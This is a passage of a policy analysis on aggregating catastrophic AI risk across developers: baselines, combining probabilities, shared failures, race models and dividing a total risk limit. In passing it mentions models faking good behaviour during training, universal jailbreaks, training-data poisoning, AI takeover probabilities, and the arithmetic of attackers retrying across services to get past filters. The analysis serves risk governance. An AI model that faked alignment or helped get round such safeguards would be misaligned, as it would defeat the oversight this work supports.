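Even careful numerical estimates can differ because developers measure from different starting points. Suppose an attack has a 0.2 percent chance per year in a world without AI and a 0.3 percent chance with the best models of 2023. Competitors' current models have raised the chance to 1.0 percent. A new, equally capable model would also have raised it to 1.0 percent on its own, and all the current models together raise it to 1.1 percent. The new model's developer could report any of the figures in the last column.

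| Baseline | Chance at baseline | Chance with new model added | Reported marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.2% | 1.0% | 0.8 points |
| AI of 2023 | 0.3% | 1.0% | 0.7 points |
| Competitors' current models | 1.0% | 1.1% | 0.1 points |

The no-AI baseline captures everything the model makes possible, but nobody can observe a present-day world without AI. Testers can approximate one by giving a comparison group only books and internet search. This works for a laboratory task, but it works less well for estimating how a whole society would have developed without AI.

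A 2023 baseline is more practical, because testers can compare a new model with a known set of older ones. Williams and colleagues cite Alaga and Chen (2025) and the Frontier Model Forum for this approach. Anthropic already uses it in its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, which depends on whether a model could replace scarce experts. The threshold includes a world with only the best models of 2023 as an example of the comparison. However, a 2023 baseline leaves any risk from the 2023 models out of the figure. In the example, that risk is 0.1 points, which the keeper would have to add back.

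Competitors' current models are the relevant baseline for a company deciding whether to release its own. For an account, this is the worst of the three baselines because it changes whenever anyone releases a model, so estimates made a few months apart may not be comparable.

A fixed baseline makes the developers' estimates comparable, but adding them together can still count the same risk more than once. If three developers had interchangeable models and each reported a risk 0.8 points above that of a world without AI, the sum would be 2.4 points, far more than the actual increase. The formula for combining the estimates has to allow for that overlap.

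### When matching a weaker competitor is harmless

Williams and colleagues trace how the competitor baseline spread to six of the thirteen frameworks published by October 2025. Anthropic's 2023 policy mentioned loosening its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with governments. A year later, the company said it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. OpenAI and Google DeepMind added similar provisions to their frameworks in 2025, though Google DeepMind later removed its broadest wording. Meta built the comparison into its highest threshold, which a model reaches only if the threat would not occur without "this particular model." Microsoft and Amazon compare their models with tools already available, which may include competitors' models.

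Suppose company A has strict safeguards and company B releases a similar model with weak ones. For A to relax its safeguards without raising the total risk, B's model has to be as capable as A believes. Companies find capability hard to judge even in their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections, it had not yet determined whether the model had definitely crossed the threshold that required them. B's safeguards also have to be as weak as A believes, but A may not know about all of them. Different techniques can provide equivalent protection, and companies appear to lack rigorous ways to measure how much protection even their own safeguards provide.

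Even if A is right about B, its argument also requires that the harm not grow with the number of users and that attackers gain nothing from having both models. The same reasoning suggests that people who would have misused A's model must be able to get B's just as easily, and that B must stay careless. If B fixed its filters a month later, A's model would become the easier one to misuse. This last condition is easiest to meet when B's model is open-weight, because B cannot recall the copies. All of these conditions hold only in a fairly narrow case, such as when an attacker needs a single capable model and can choose freely among them.

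### Five small steps

Besides the gradual accumulation described earlier, Williams and colleagues warn that standards could fall suddenly if one careless company prompted many others to lower their safeguards at once. The invented example below shows how far gradual accumulation can go. Three developers take turns releasing models. Each compares its new model with the best one already on the market and releases it if the yearly chance of an attack rises by less than a fifth, which all three consider small.

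| Release | Chance of attack per year | Rise over previous release | Rise since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00% | – | – |
| 1, by A | 1.18% | 0.18 points | 0.18 points |
| 2, by B | 1.39% | 0.21 points | 0.39 points |
| 3, by C | 1.64% | 0.25 points | 0.64 points |
| 4, by A | 1.94% | 0.30 points | 0.94 points |
| 5, by B | 2.29% | 0.35 points | 1.29 points |

Every release raises the risk by 18 percent, so every developer follows the rule and can truthfully report a small increase, but after five releases the risk has more than doubled. The rule also permits a larger increase with each release, because the percentage applies to a higher starting level. B can add 0.35 points in the fifth release, nearly twice what A added in the first.

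A limit of half a point above the original level would have stopped the third release. C might fairly complain that A and B had already used most of the allowance, so a fixed limit also raises the question of how to divide the allowance among developers.

The drift would be harder to notice in real estimates. If each developer's figure could be wrong by a factor of ten, nobody could reliably detect a rise of 18 percent, and five assessors in a row might honestly report no clear change. Running the same scenario model on the first and fifth releases would be more likely to reveal the difference, because the two results would share many errors.

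### The developers' defense

Developers have a serious case for comparing themselves with competitors, because safeguards take time and money, and a strict filter on one developer's model does little good if attackers can get the same help from another's. OpenAI's framework also sets conditions for reducing safeguards. The company promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, acknowledge the change publicly, and share information supporting its claim that overall risk has not meaningfully increased.

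Anthropic also uses comparison to raise its standards. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models can show they have contained catastrophic risk, Anthropic commits to matching or exceeding their overall risk reduction, and to delaying its own development until it can. It makes a similar commitment to delay, if necessary, when it has a clear lead.

Another argument for using marginal risk is that it is usually easier to measure than absolute risk, because catastrophes are rare and there is little evidence about them. Williams and colleagues accept this and consider marginal risk a sensible measure in general. They object specifically to using competitors as the baseline.

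They point out that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. European transport regulation does compare risks, but it requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. The closest precedent they find for the developers' reasoning is in virus research, where one more laboratory may add little risk if several already work with the same virus. But those laboratories are strictly regulated, unlike frontier developers.

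OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer does constrain it, but still lets its standards fall if that developer's safeguards get worse. The commitments also depend on information that companies may not have. Anthropic acknowledges that it often won't know enough to tell whether one of its competitor scenarios applies.

An account can let the developer choose its release baseline but also require a second figure measured from a fixed baseline. For the fifth release in the example, B would report that its model added 0.35 points to the risk from existing models and that the total was now 1.29 points above the original level. B could still argue that its own addition was small, but it would have to report the larger figure too.

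## Adding the estimates together

Once developers have produced comparable estimates for an event, the keeper of an aggregate account can combine them. The right method depends on how the catastrophe would come about. Adding the estimates is nearly accurate for unrelated accidents at different companies. It doesn't work for attacks, because an attacker who fails with one company's model can try another's. It also doesn't work when users switch between models, or when developers are racing and only the first to finish matters. The worked examples use invented developers and figures.

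### Separate accidents

Suppose developer 1 has a probability p₁ of causing a catastrophe this year, developer 2 has a probability p₂, and so on up to developer n. Developer 1 gets through the year safely with probability 1 − p₁. If the failures are independent, so that a failure at one company makes a failure at another neither more nor less likely, multiplying these probabilities gives the chance that every developer gets through safely. The chance of at least one catastrophe is the remainder:

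Total risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If ten developers each have a 1 percent risk per year, their combined risk is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6 percent a year. Over ten years, it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent.

Adding the ten figures gives 10 percent, which is slightly too high because it counts a year with two failures twice. If the individual figures are right, the sum is an upper bound, even when the failures are not independent. But it is only informative when the risks are small. Over ten years, the sum reaches 100 percent, which rules nothing out.

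The ten-year figure also assumes that the yearly risk is known and that each year is independent. Suppose instead that the risk is unknown, and that each developer's yearly risk is equally likely to be 0.1 percent or 1.9 percent, with the same figure applying to all ten. The average is still 1 percent, but the chance of a catastrophe within ten years falls from 63 percent to about 47 percent. If the lower figure is correct, the industry will probably avoid a catastrophe for the decade. A long-run total therefore depends on why the yearly estimate is uncertain as well as on its size.

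### Failures with a shared cause

A common-cause failure is one fault or event that makes several developers' safeguards fail together. Suppose that 0.3 points of each developer's 1 percent come from one shared cause, such as a faulty update to a filter that all ten use, and the other 0.7 points come from causes specific to that developer. The total is 1 − (1 − 0.003)(1 − 0.007)¹⁰, or about 7.1 percent a year. If the whole 1 percent comes from the shared cause, either all ten fail or none do, and the total is 1 percent.

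| Source of each developer's 1% | At least one fails | Two or more fail | All ten fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entirely its own | 9.6% | 0.4% | Almost zero |
| 0.3 points shared, 0.7 its own | 7.1% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Entirely shared | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Dependence looks safer in the first column of percentages only because it concentrates the same expected number of failures into rarer and larger disasters. Every row averages one developer failure every ten years. Ten simultaneous failures could easily do more than ten times the damage of one, since emergency services would have to deal with all of them at once and customers would have no unaffected model to switch to. A government that tracked only the chance of at least one catastrophe would reward developers for all buying the same filter.

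Within a single company, dependence between safeguards raises the risk of a disaster. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safeguards that each fail 10 percent of the time, where a disaster requires all ten to fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of disaster is one in ten billion. If they are perfectly correlated, the chance is 10 percent, the same as with only one safeguard. A developer that wrongly assumes its safeguards are independent will therefore report too low a risk, and combining the developers' figures correctly won't fix that error.

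Shared training methods could create both kinds of dependence. Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for making AI systems behave safely against seven conditions under which they might fail. Three of the cheapest techniques train a model on ratings from people, on ratings from another AI, or on supervision from a weaker system. By their analysis, all three are vulnerable to the same five conditions, including a model that learns early in training to fake good behavior and a task on which judging an answer is about as hard as producing one. Many developers already train on human ratings as a standard step, so a weakness in that method could affect several of them at once. Dung and Mai call their theoretical analysis exploratory. It identifies plausible shared causes but does not measure how much of each developer's risk comes from them.

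Insurers worry about the same problem because a single event that triggers thousands of claims can bankrupt them. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, report that three companies' models underlie more than 80 percent of deployments, so a defect in one could spread to many businesses. They also describe problems that could affect several developers at once: poisoned training data that reaches every developer, a "universal jailbreak" that defeats many models' safeguards, and flaws in the protocols that AI agents use to connect to other software. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a bank or market where many agents run on one underlying model.

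So far, researchers have demonstrated these cross-company attacks only as proofs of concept, and none has caused a major loss. Trout and colleagues add that developers rebuild much of their technology every few months, which gives a hidden flaw less time to spread. This frequent rebuilding is a good reason not to assume a large shared risk from old software bugs, but it is less reassuring about training methods, which developers may carry over from one model to the next.

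The keeper cannot work out the shared portion from the developers' totals. Each developer would have to break its estimate down by cause so that the keeper could match causes across companies. Until then, the keeper can only give a range. However the risks depend on one another, the chance of at least one catastrophe lies between the largest single estimate and the sum of all the estimates. For the ten developers, that range is 1 to 10 percent.

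### Attackers who can choose

Suppose five services each stop 95 percent of attempts to get help with an attack, and the attempts are independent. Someone who tries one service once has a 5 percent chance of getting help. Someone who tries all five once has a chance of 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent. If one of the five stops only 50 percent of attempts, that chance rises to about 59 percent.

Improving an already strong service then makes little difference. Raising one of the four strong services from 95 to 99 percent lowers the attacker's chance only from 59 to about 58 percent, while bringing the weak service up to 95 percent lowers it to 23 percent. An attacker who knows which service is weak can make all five attempts there, and if the attempts are independent, at least one succeeds about 97 percent of the time. Even a service that stops 95 percent of attempts lets an attacker through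 about 64 percent of the time if it allows 20 independent tries. A developer should therefore report how many tries a user gets before losing access, as well as the share of attempts it blocks.

Real attempts are not fully independent. If all five services use the same filter, a request that fails on one may fail on all, and the attacker's chance might stay near 5 percent. But a trick that defeats the filter once would then work on all five. If one of the models is open-weight, as capable as the others, and users can strip out its safeguards, the attacker's chance is close to 100 percent however well the other services block harmful requests.

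To turn these chances into a yearly risk, the keeper has to count attackers rather than developers. Suppose m people attempt an attack in a year. Each gets the help they need with probability g, and that help leads to a catastrophe with probability s. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − gs)ᵐ. With ten attackers and s at 1 percent, the yearly risk is about 2.2 percent if all five services are strong and about 5.8 percent if one is weak.

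Adding the developers' own figures could give a total that is much too low. Suppose the developer of each of the five strong services counts only the two attackers who would try that service first. Each developer would report a risk of 0.1 percent, and the sum would be 0.5 percent, less than a quarter of the correct figure. The missing risk comes from attackers who fail with one service and go on to the next. No developer sees that whole sequence, so the keeper has to estimate misuse across the whole market.

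### Users who switch models

Ordinary users also move between models, so subtracting one developer's entry from a total can be misleading. Suppose Developer A has 60 million users, and its model adds 0.1 percentage points of yearly risk for every 10 million. Developer B, which is less careful, has 40 million users, and its model adds 0.2 points for every 10 million. A's risk is then 0.6 percent and B's is 0.8 percent, for a sum of 1.4 percent.

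If A withdrew its model, subtracting its estimate from the total would leave 0.8 percent. But if all of A's users moved to B, the risk from B would rise to 2 percent, and A's withdrawal would have increased the total risk. If only half of them moved and the rest stopped using AI, the total would stay at 1.4 percent. Similarly, a careful new company could lower the total by drawing users away from B, even though it would add another estimate to the sum.

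An account of today's risk counts users where they are, so the possibility of users switching doesn't affect it. But anyone who uses the account to predict the effect of a ban, a delay or a new competitor needs to state how many users they assume would switch and where those users would go.

### Krueger's argument and the race model

In 2026, the AI researcher David Krueger used a rough version of the sum to criticize developers' reliance on marginal risk. There are only three to ten frontier developers, depending on which companies are counted. If they share the risk about equally, each contributes between a tenth and a third of the total. Krueger doubted that dividing the probability of human extinction by ten or less would make an unacceptable risk acceptable. For example, if the total were 10 percent, each of ten developers would still be responsible for about 1 percent.

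One reply modeled a race to show that a developer's marginal contribution can be far smaller than that. In the model, three developers are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Each has an 80 percent chance of reaching a system that could kill everyone, and a 10 percent chance of having made it safe enough by then. The first developer to reach such a system decides the outcome, because a safe system would prevent unsafe ones from arising later.

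The chance that at least one developer gets there is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2 percent, and the chance of disaster is nine-tenths of that, about 89.3 percent. The chance of disaster would be 86.4 percent with two developers and 72 percent with one. The third developer adds only 2.9 points, about a thirtieth of the total rather than a third.

Krueger accepted that the original calculation was too simple but replied that it works better when the risks are smaller. The same race model supports this. If each developer had a 1 percent chance of reaching a dangerous system instead of 80 percent, the third developer would account for about 0.9 percentage points of the 2.7 percent total, almost exactly a third. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how large the risks are, since one more developer adds little when a disaster is already nearly certain.

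That is a poor defense of the third developer, because the world would still face an 89 percent chance of disaster. The model's results also depend heavily on what developers report.

| What each of the three reports | Each developer's figure | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Risk if it were the only developer | 72% | 216% |
| Risk that it adds to the other two | 2.9 points | 8.6 points |
| Chance that it finishes first with an unsafe system | 29.8% | 89.3% |

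Only the last row adds up to the true total, because only one developer can finish first. The independence formula would not give the true total from the first row either. Applied to three risks of 72 percent, it gives about 98 percent, because it leaves out the possibility that a safe winner would stop the others. An account of race risks should therefore record each developer's chance of finishing first and failing. Developers would find that hard to estimate, since it depends on their rivals' progress as well as their own.

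The race model leaves out the effect of competition on safety. Krueger noted that developers may compete harder and take more risks when there are more of them. If competition among ten developers raised each one's yearly accident risk from 1 to 1.5 percent, the total risk would rise from 9.6 to about 14 percent, and no developer could attribute the increase to its own decisions alone. Krueger also thought that if one project's risk were as high as in the reply, its leaders would have little reason to go first, and the main problem would be assuring each developer that the others would hold back too.

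### Checking the total against expert judgment

The keeper can also ask experts directly how likely the whole field is to cause a catastrophe. The largest recent attempt is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the survey of 272 experts described earlier. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The experts came from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. They rated only the risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk.

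For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely each level was over the next five years. MIT FutureTech, a research group involved in the survey, lists definitions for ten kinds of harm. Catastrophes included mass deaths, huge financial losses, a total surveillance state and a global collapse of democracy. The percentages given earlier assumed practical, cost-effective safeguards. The experts also gave estimates assuming that companies and governments would add no new safeguards.

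The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if no new safeguards are added. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity.

| Risk | No new safeguards (95% interval) | Practical safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
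| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

The intervals describe uncertainty about the panel's average. Individual experts disagreed much more widely, especially about the chance of a catastrophe.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* warns against combining these figures as if the risks were independent, because the experts never estimated the joint probability and the outcomes are probably correlated. The categories also overlap. Eighteen independent risks of 10 percent each would give an 85 percent chance of at least one catastrophe in five years. If one underlying danger accounted for most of the estimates, the combined chance could be as low as 21.5 percent, the highest figure in the table.

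The panel may also have been too pessimistic. Of the 826 people the researchers invited directly or through colleagues, 20 percent completed the survey, and those who did may worry about AI risk more than other experts do. Earlier research also found that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with strong track records do.

Even so, comparing the panel's figure with a bottom-up total is useful. Suppose the developers' figures for weapons and cyberattacks came to 2 percent over five years, about a tenth of the panel's figure. The developers might have left out attackers who combine several models. The panel might have included dangers outside the account, since its category covers governments' autonomous weapons as well as lone attackers using commercial AI tools. It would be better to ask a panel the account's own question and investigate any remaining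 difference than to average the two figures, which would hide the reason for the gap.

### Publishing more than one number

One high estimate can dominate a total. Suppose nine developers each report a yearly risk of 0.1 percent and the tenth reports 5 percent. The total is about 5.9 percent, and the tenth developer accounts for roughly 85 percent of it. If the other nine all halved their risk, the total would only fall to about 5.4 percent. This weighting is appropriate if the tenth developer really is fifty times as dangerous as each of the others. But that developer may just have been more candid or hired a more pessimistic assessor, and the published total would then direct attention to the wrong company.

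One high answer can also dominate a single estimate. If nine experts put a risk at 0.1 percent and one puts it at 10 percent, the average is about 1.1 percent, while the median is 0.1 percent. The survey reports averages, so a minority of very worried experts could have raised its figures considerably. But dropping the high estimate would be a mistake, since the lone expert may have noticed something the others missed. The keeper should publish both the average and the median, and show the total with and without the largest entry.

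There is little established practice for combining AI risks. Ziosi and colleagues found that methods for judging whether a frontier AI system's overall risk is acceptable remain underdeveloped. Developers' frameworks tend to judge each risk separately and often have no explicit rule for combining them. Other industries use weighted sums, models of how risks interact, and rules that let a company offset an increase in one risk with an equal or larger reduction in another. Few researchers have studied whether these methods work for frontier AI, where the harms range from financial losses to mass death and violations of rights. Ziosi and colleagues considered several risks from one system, but an industry-wide account would also have to combine the results across companies.

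They also warn that a single score can hide uncertainty and look more precise than it is. Risk management standards, they note, do not require one. For the ten developers in the first example, the keeper could publish the range of 1 to 10 percent, a central estimate of 7.1 percent, and the assumption behind it that three-tenths of each developer's risk comes from a shared cause. Misuse would have a separate line based on the number of attackers.

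Insurers use scenarios to show how bad a loss could be as well as how likely it is. Trout and colleagues, whose lead author works for a company in the AI insurance business, want risk modelers to do the same for AI. For each scenario, the modelers would define an event, trace how losses spread, and estimate the 1-in-100-year or 1-in-250-year loss, which has a 1 percent or 0.4 percent chance of being equaled or exceeded in any year.

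An AI account would need to include losses rarer than the 1-in-250-year loss. Suppose a failure at one developer kills 10,000 people, separate failures at two kill 20,000, and a simultaneous failure at all ten kills a million. The 1-in-250-year loss is 20,000 deaths whether the developers' risks are independent or partly shared, because even with partly shared risks the joint failure has only a 0.3 percent chance per year, which is less than 1 in 250. The 1-in-500-year loss is still 20,000 deaths if the risks are independent, but a million if they are partly shared.

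The 0.3 percent would have to come from models and expert judgment, because no record of past accidents could establish it. Trout and colleagues give a somewhat encouraging example from nuclear power, where insurers were rating incidents with remarkable accuracy by the 1970s despite very little data. But those insurers employed engineers and inspected the plants extensively. An account that relied on the developers' published reports would have much weaker evidence.

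## Setting a total limit and dividing it among developers

Once an account has a total, a government could limit it. No government has done so for AI, and most published proposals limit the risk from one model or one company. Those limits do not control the total, because the number of models and companies can grow. Suppose a regulator allows each model a 1 in 50,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe. A company with five models could then impose a yearly risk of about 1 in 10,000, and four such companies could together impose about 1 in 2,500.

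Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues for regulating large developers as companies, with less emphasis on particular models or uses. A limit on each company's risk would stop a developer from gaining a bigger allowance by releasing more models. However, the total allowed risk would still rise whenever a new company entered the industry, unless one limit covered all companies together.

### Numerical thresholds for AI

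Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung published the founding paper on numerical limits for AI in 2024. They offered a method but no specific figure. Because AI risk is so hard to estimate, they recommended using a risk threshold mainly to set capability thresholds, not to decide directly whether a company may release a model.

Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) cover eight kinds of harm in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, but their thresholds are mostly in words, not numbers. A model crosses the threshold for CBRN weapons if it is "substantially more useful" to an attacker than sources such as scientific papers and technical manuals. Where their examples need percentages, they use x and y as placeholders for others to fill in. They also recommend a margin of safety, such as setting the threshold for an open-weight model halfway to the level of a human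 expert.

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), Anterola, Ball and colleagues estimate in dollars how much harm AI adds through cyberattacks. They multiply the number of attacks per year by the chance that each succeeds and the harm from each success, then compare the results with and without AI. On their central assumptions, a model able to carry out a whole network intrusion would add more than $1 billion a year in harm if the public could use it. Keeping the added harm below $1 billion would require cutting effective exposure to about 1.5 percent of its level under public access. They chose many of the inputs themselves, and they found too little evidence on biological weapons to give any figure. Their goal is a common minimum standard for all companies rather than a cap on the companies' combined risk.

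Among AI proposals, *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, comes closest to dividing a total limit among developers. It suggests that the US government could require each company to keep its existential risk below a set level, such as 1 percent per month. Its example assumes AI would take about 18 months to go from automating all coding to outperforming top human experts at almost everything. It puts the chance of an irreversible AI takeover at 75 percent if companies go at full speed, and at around 40 percent with regulation that still keeps the US ahead of China. Dividing that 40 percent among three companies over 18 months gives roughly 1 percent per company per month.

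The arithmetic works for 18 months, since three companies that each run a 1 percent risk a month would produce a total risk of about 42 percent. But the 18-month period assumes that companies develop at full speed, and the regulation is meant to slow them down. If the period stretched to 30 months, the same monthly limit would allow a total risk of about 60 percent. A monthly limit therefore needs to be combined with a limit on total risk over the whole period.

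Official positions are much less specific. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define thresholds for intolerable risk, and 27 countries and the EU said they intended to do the same. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) reported that no major jurisdiction had yet publicly decided what failure rate is acceptable for high-risk AI. Most of the 166 experts in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) thought that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone.

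### Precedents from other industries

Aviation and nuclear power have had numerical limits for decades, but these apply to each hour of flight or each plant. Ziosi and colleagues report that the US standard for a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely is no more than 1 in a billion per flight-hour. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), rather than the companies, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. If airlines flew 100 million hours a year with failures at exactly the permitted rate, they could expect one such failure per decade. At a billion hours a year, they could expect one every year while still meeting the standard.

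UK nuclear regulators consider a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year unacceptable and one below 1 in a million broadly acceptable. Between the two, under the usual principle in British safety regulation, the operator must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

US pesticide law comes closer to a shared limit. The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 requires the Environmental Protection Agency to consider a person's combined exposure to a pesticide from food, water and household use, as well as the cumulative effects of different pesticides that harm the body in the same way. The agency has compared the total allowed exposure to a cup that each use partly fills. If the cup is full, a manufacturer can't add a new use unless exposure from existing uses falls.

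Without a shared limit, the small risks from individual satellites can add up. Since 2001, a US government guideline has set a limit of 1 in 10,000 on the risk that a large object falling back to Earth will injure or kill someone. According to the FAA's *Report to Congress Reentry Disposal of Satellites* (2023), the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) checks this risk for each spacecraft separately and does not account for the cumulative risk. If 6,000 satellites fell in a year, each with a risk of exactly 1 in 10,000, the expected number of casualties would be 0.6.

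The FAA forecast the same figure, 0.6 casualties a year, for 2035, assuming that companies complete twelve planned satellite networks and that debris from Starlink, SpaceX's internet satellites, survives the fall. Starlink launches accounted for more than 85 percent of the expected risk. But SpaceX maintains that the satellites burn up completely, and its report for December 2025 to May 2026 claimed "no calculable risk to life on the ground." The FAA acknowledged that the increase in risk is minimal if SpaceX is right, and thought it worth finding out definitively. FCC (2026) approved 7,500 more Starlink satellites, for a total of 15,000. Most of the estimate depends on whether one company's claim about its own product is true, and an AI total could easily have the same weakness.

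### A limit of 1 in 10,000

Suppose a government allows the AI industry a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe, or 100 in a million. It reserves a fifth of this, 20 in a million, for common-cause failures and divides the remaining 80 equally among four developers, giving each 20 in a million, or 1 in 50,000. Because these probabilities are so small, adding them gives almost exactly the combined risk.

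The reserve is necessary because charging each company for a failure that all four share would count it four times.

If a fifth developer enters the market and also receives 20 in a million, the total rises to 120, which is over the limit. If the government instead divides the 80 among all five, each gets 16 in a million, or 1 in 62,500, and any of the original four that was using its full share must cut its risk by a fifth. Giving the newcomer the reserve would leave nothing for shared failures. The government could instead set aside an allowance for newcomers from the start, but the original four would then have smaller shares even if nobody else entered.

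Open-weight models complicate the division further. Their risk carries over into later years, so a release that takes 5 in a million from its developer's share may take the same amount every year afterward. A developer that released several such models could have none of its share left for new ones.

The choice of total matters more than these details. A risk of 1 percent a month, as in the AI Futures Project's example, is about 11 percent a year, more than 5,000 times the 1 in 50,000 allotted to each developer. If the risk is anywhere near that high, the limit would effectively ban frontier development, but it would barely constrain a developer whose true risk was 1 in a million. People who disagree this much about the size of the risk are unlikely to agree on a limit, however fairly the government divides it.

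### Ways to divide the limit

The table compares equal shares with shares based on use for four invented developers. All risks and shares are in chances per million per year.

| Developer | Share of all use | Estimated risk | Equal share | Share by use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 30 | 20 | 40 |
| B | 30% | 25 | 20 | 24 |
| C | 15% | 15 | 20 | 12 |
| D | 5% | 10 | 20 | 4 |
| Total | 100% | 80 | 80 | 80 |

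The industry as a whole is at its limit of 80. Under equal shares, A and B are over their limits, although A has the lowest risk per unit of use. Equal shares are simple and hard to manipulate, and the AI Futures Project's uniform monthly limit amounts to the same rule.

If the total is divided by use, B, C and D exceed their limits instead. This rule suits harms that grow with the number of users, but makes little sense for an accident inside a developer's own laboratory. It also rewards a company for growing. Dividing the total by capability would have a worse side effect, because the developer with the most dangerous model would get the largest allowance. No published AI proposal appears to divide a total by either measure.

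Trading would let developers correct a poor initial division. Under equal shares, A could buy 10 in a million from D, and B could buy 5 from C, so that all four complied without reducing their risk. A developer that could reduce its risk cheaply would also gain by doing so and selling its spare allowance. But the trade is safe only if the risk estimates are right. If D's true risk is 20 rather than 10, it has no allowance to spare, and the sale lets the industry's total reach 90.

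Published trading schemes avoid this problem by trading computing power, which an inspector can count, rather than risk itself. The most developed is Christoph's plan for training permits, described earlier. The AI Futures Project has proposed an international plan in which, as quoted in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), countries would cap their production of computing power and robots, auction permits and let the buyers trade them. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) aims at efficiency and sustainability. It covers only the computing power that companies use to run models for consumers, and deliberately leaves training uncapped.

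Insurance would put a price on risk without dividing a fixed total among developers. If a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, a 1 in 50,000 chance of one each year is an expected annual loss of $20 million. A developer with A's risk would pay about $30 million a year, before the insurer's costs and profit, and could save $10 million of that by reducing its risk to an equal share. But it might well prefer to pay, and then nothing would keep the industry below its limit.

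Ordinary insurers also can't cover the largest losses. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds for these. Investors in such bonds earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens, so the interest they demand reflects how likely they think the disaster is. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) instead proposes making frontier developers jointly liable for catastrophic damage that one of them caused but could not pay for. If a developer caused $500 billion of damage and could pay only $200 billion, the others would owe the remaining $300 billion. Each developer would then have a financial reason to care about its rivals' safeguards.

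The case for joint liability rests partly on the worry that a company has little reason to avoid causing damage it could never afford to pay for. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds little evidence that this worry, in its traditional form, applies to the major AI developers. However, it identifies a collective problem, which is that one AI accident comparable to the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant could devastate the whole industry. None of these schemes would help after a catastrophe that left nobody to pay or receive compensation.

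### What would happen after a breach

Nobody can observe a company exceeding its risk limit, so an assessor has to judge whether it has. A developer with a 1 percent risk of catastrophe per year, 500 times its share in the example, would still have about a 90 percent chance of getting through ten years without one.

The AI Futures Project proposes that the government require several outside assessors to estimate each company's risk for a coming period. The assessors would have the same access as the company's employees, and the official figure would be a weighted average of their estimates, with the same weights for every company. The group admits that companies would put pressure on the assessors, and that a hostile government could use such subjective judgments to punish a company it disliked. Limits on computing power would be harder to abuse in this way.

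An assessor's estimate will usually be a range, so the rule must also cover cases where that range overlaps the threshold. Raman and colleagues recommend further testing in those cases. If the whole range is above the developer's share, the most direct response is to stop whatever causes the excess, such as by withdrawing a model or delaying a training run until better safeguards are in place. Raman and colleagues don't think every breach should lead to an immediate halt, but they cite a survey in which almost 97 percent of experts considered one technically feasible. Christoph suggests random audits and escalating penalties for breaking the permit rules. Fines may deter false reports but don't make a dangerous model safer.

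The total can also exceed the limit even when every developer stays within its share. Suppose all four developers switch to the same filter supplier and the common-cause risk rises from 20 to 35 in a million. If they are all using their full shares, the total rises to 115 in a million. The government could cut every share by about a fifth, but it would probably be better to require some of the developers to use a different supplier. The rules would have to give it that power in advance, because no developer would have exceeded its share.

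No existing body could enforce such a limit. Anterola and colleagues call even their common standard for cyberattacks "verifiable now but not yet enforceable," because California's SB 53 penalizes a developer only for failing to follow its own framework. They think enforcement could come through the EU's code of practice or a successor to the California law. In the US, an agency with the power to compel audits might need an act of Congress. Developers could try to agree on a limit among themselves, if competition law allowed it.

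### Objections to a risk budget

One objection is that the estimates are too rough to enforce a limit of 1 in 50,000. Anthropic's August range for novel biological weapons works out to between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 per year, which includes even the whole industry's limit of 1 in 10,000. MIRI responds that good risk management requires a number, even if it is a guess, and that the number should be updated as knowledge improves. This is a good reason to publish estimates, but a weaker reason to fine a company over a small excess. A regulator could still use a budget to find developers whose entire range is far above their share. For closer cases, it could follow Koessler and colleagues and use the limit to set capability thresholds, which testers can check more reliably.

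A budget might also protect the companies that already have a share. If the government gave the whole allowance to existing developers, a newcomer would have to buy its share from a competitor, which could refuse to sell. Auctions would help, but the richest companies could outbid everyone else. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* notes that under the international permit plan, ownership would remain concentrated in a narrow group even if the public received the proceeds. Making shares expire each year and reserving some of the allowance for newcomers would reduce the advantage of existing companies but not remove it, because a small developer would still have to pay for the same assessments as a large one.

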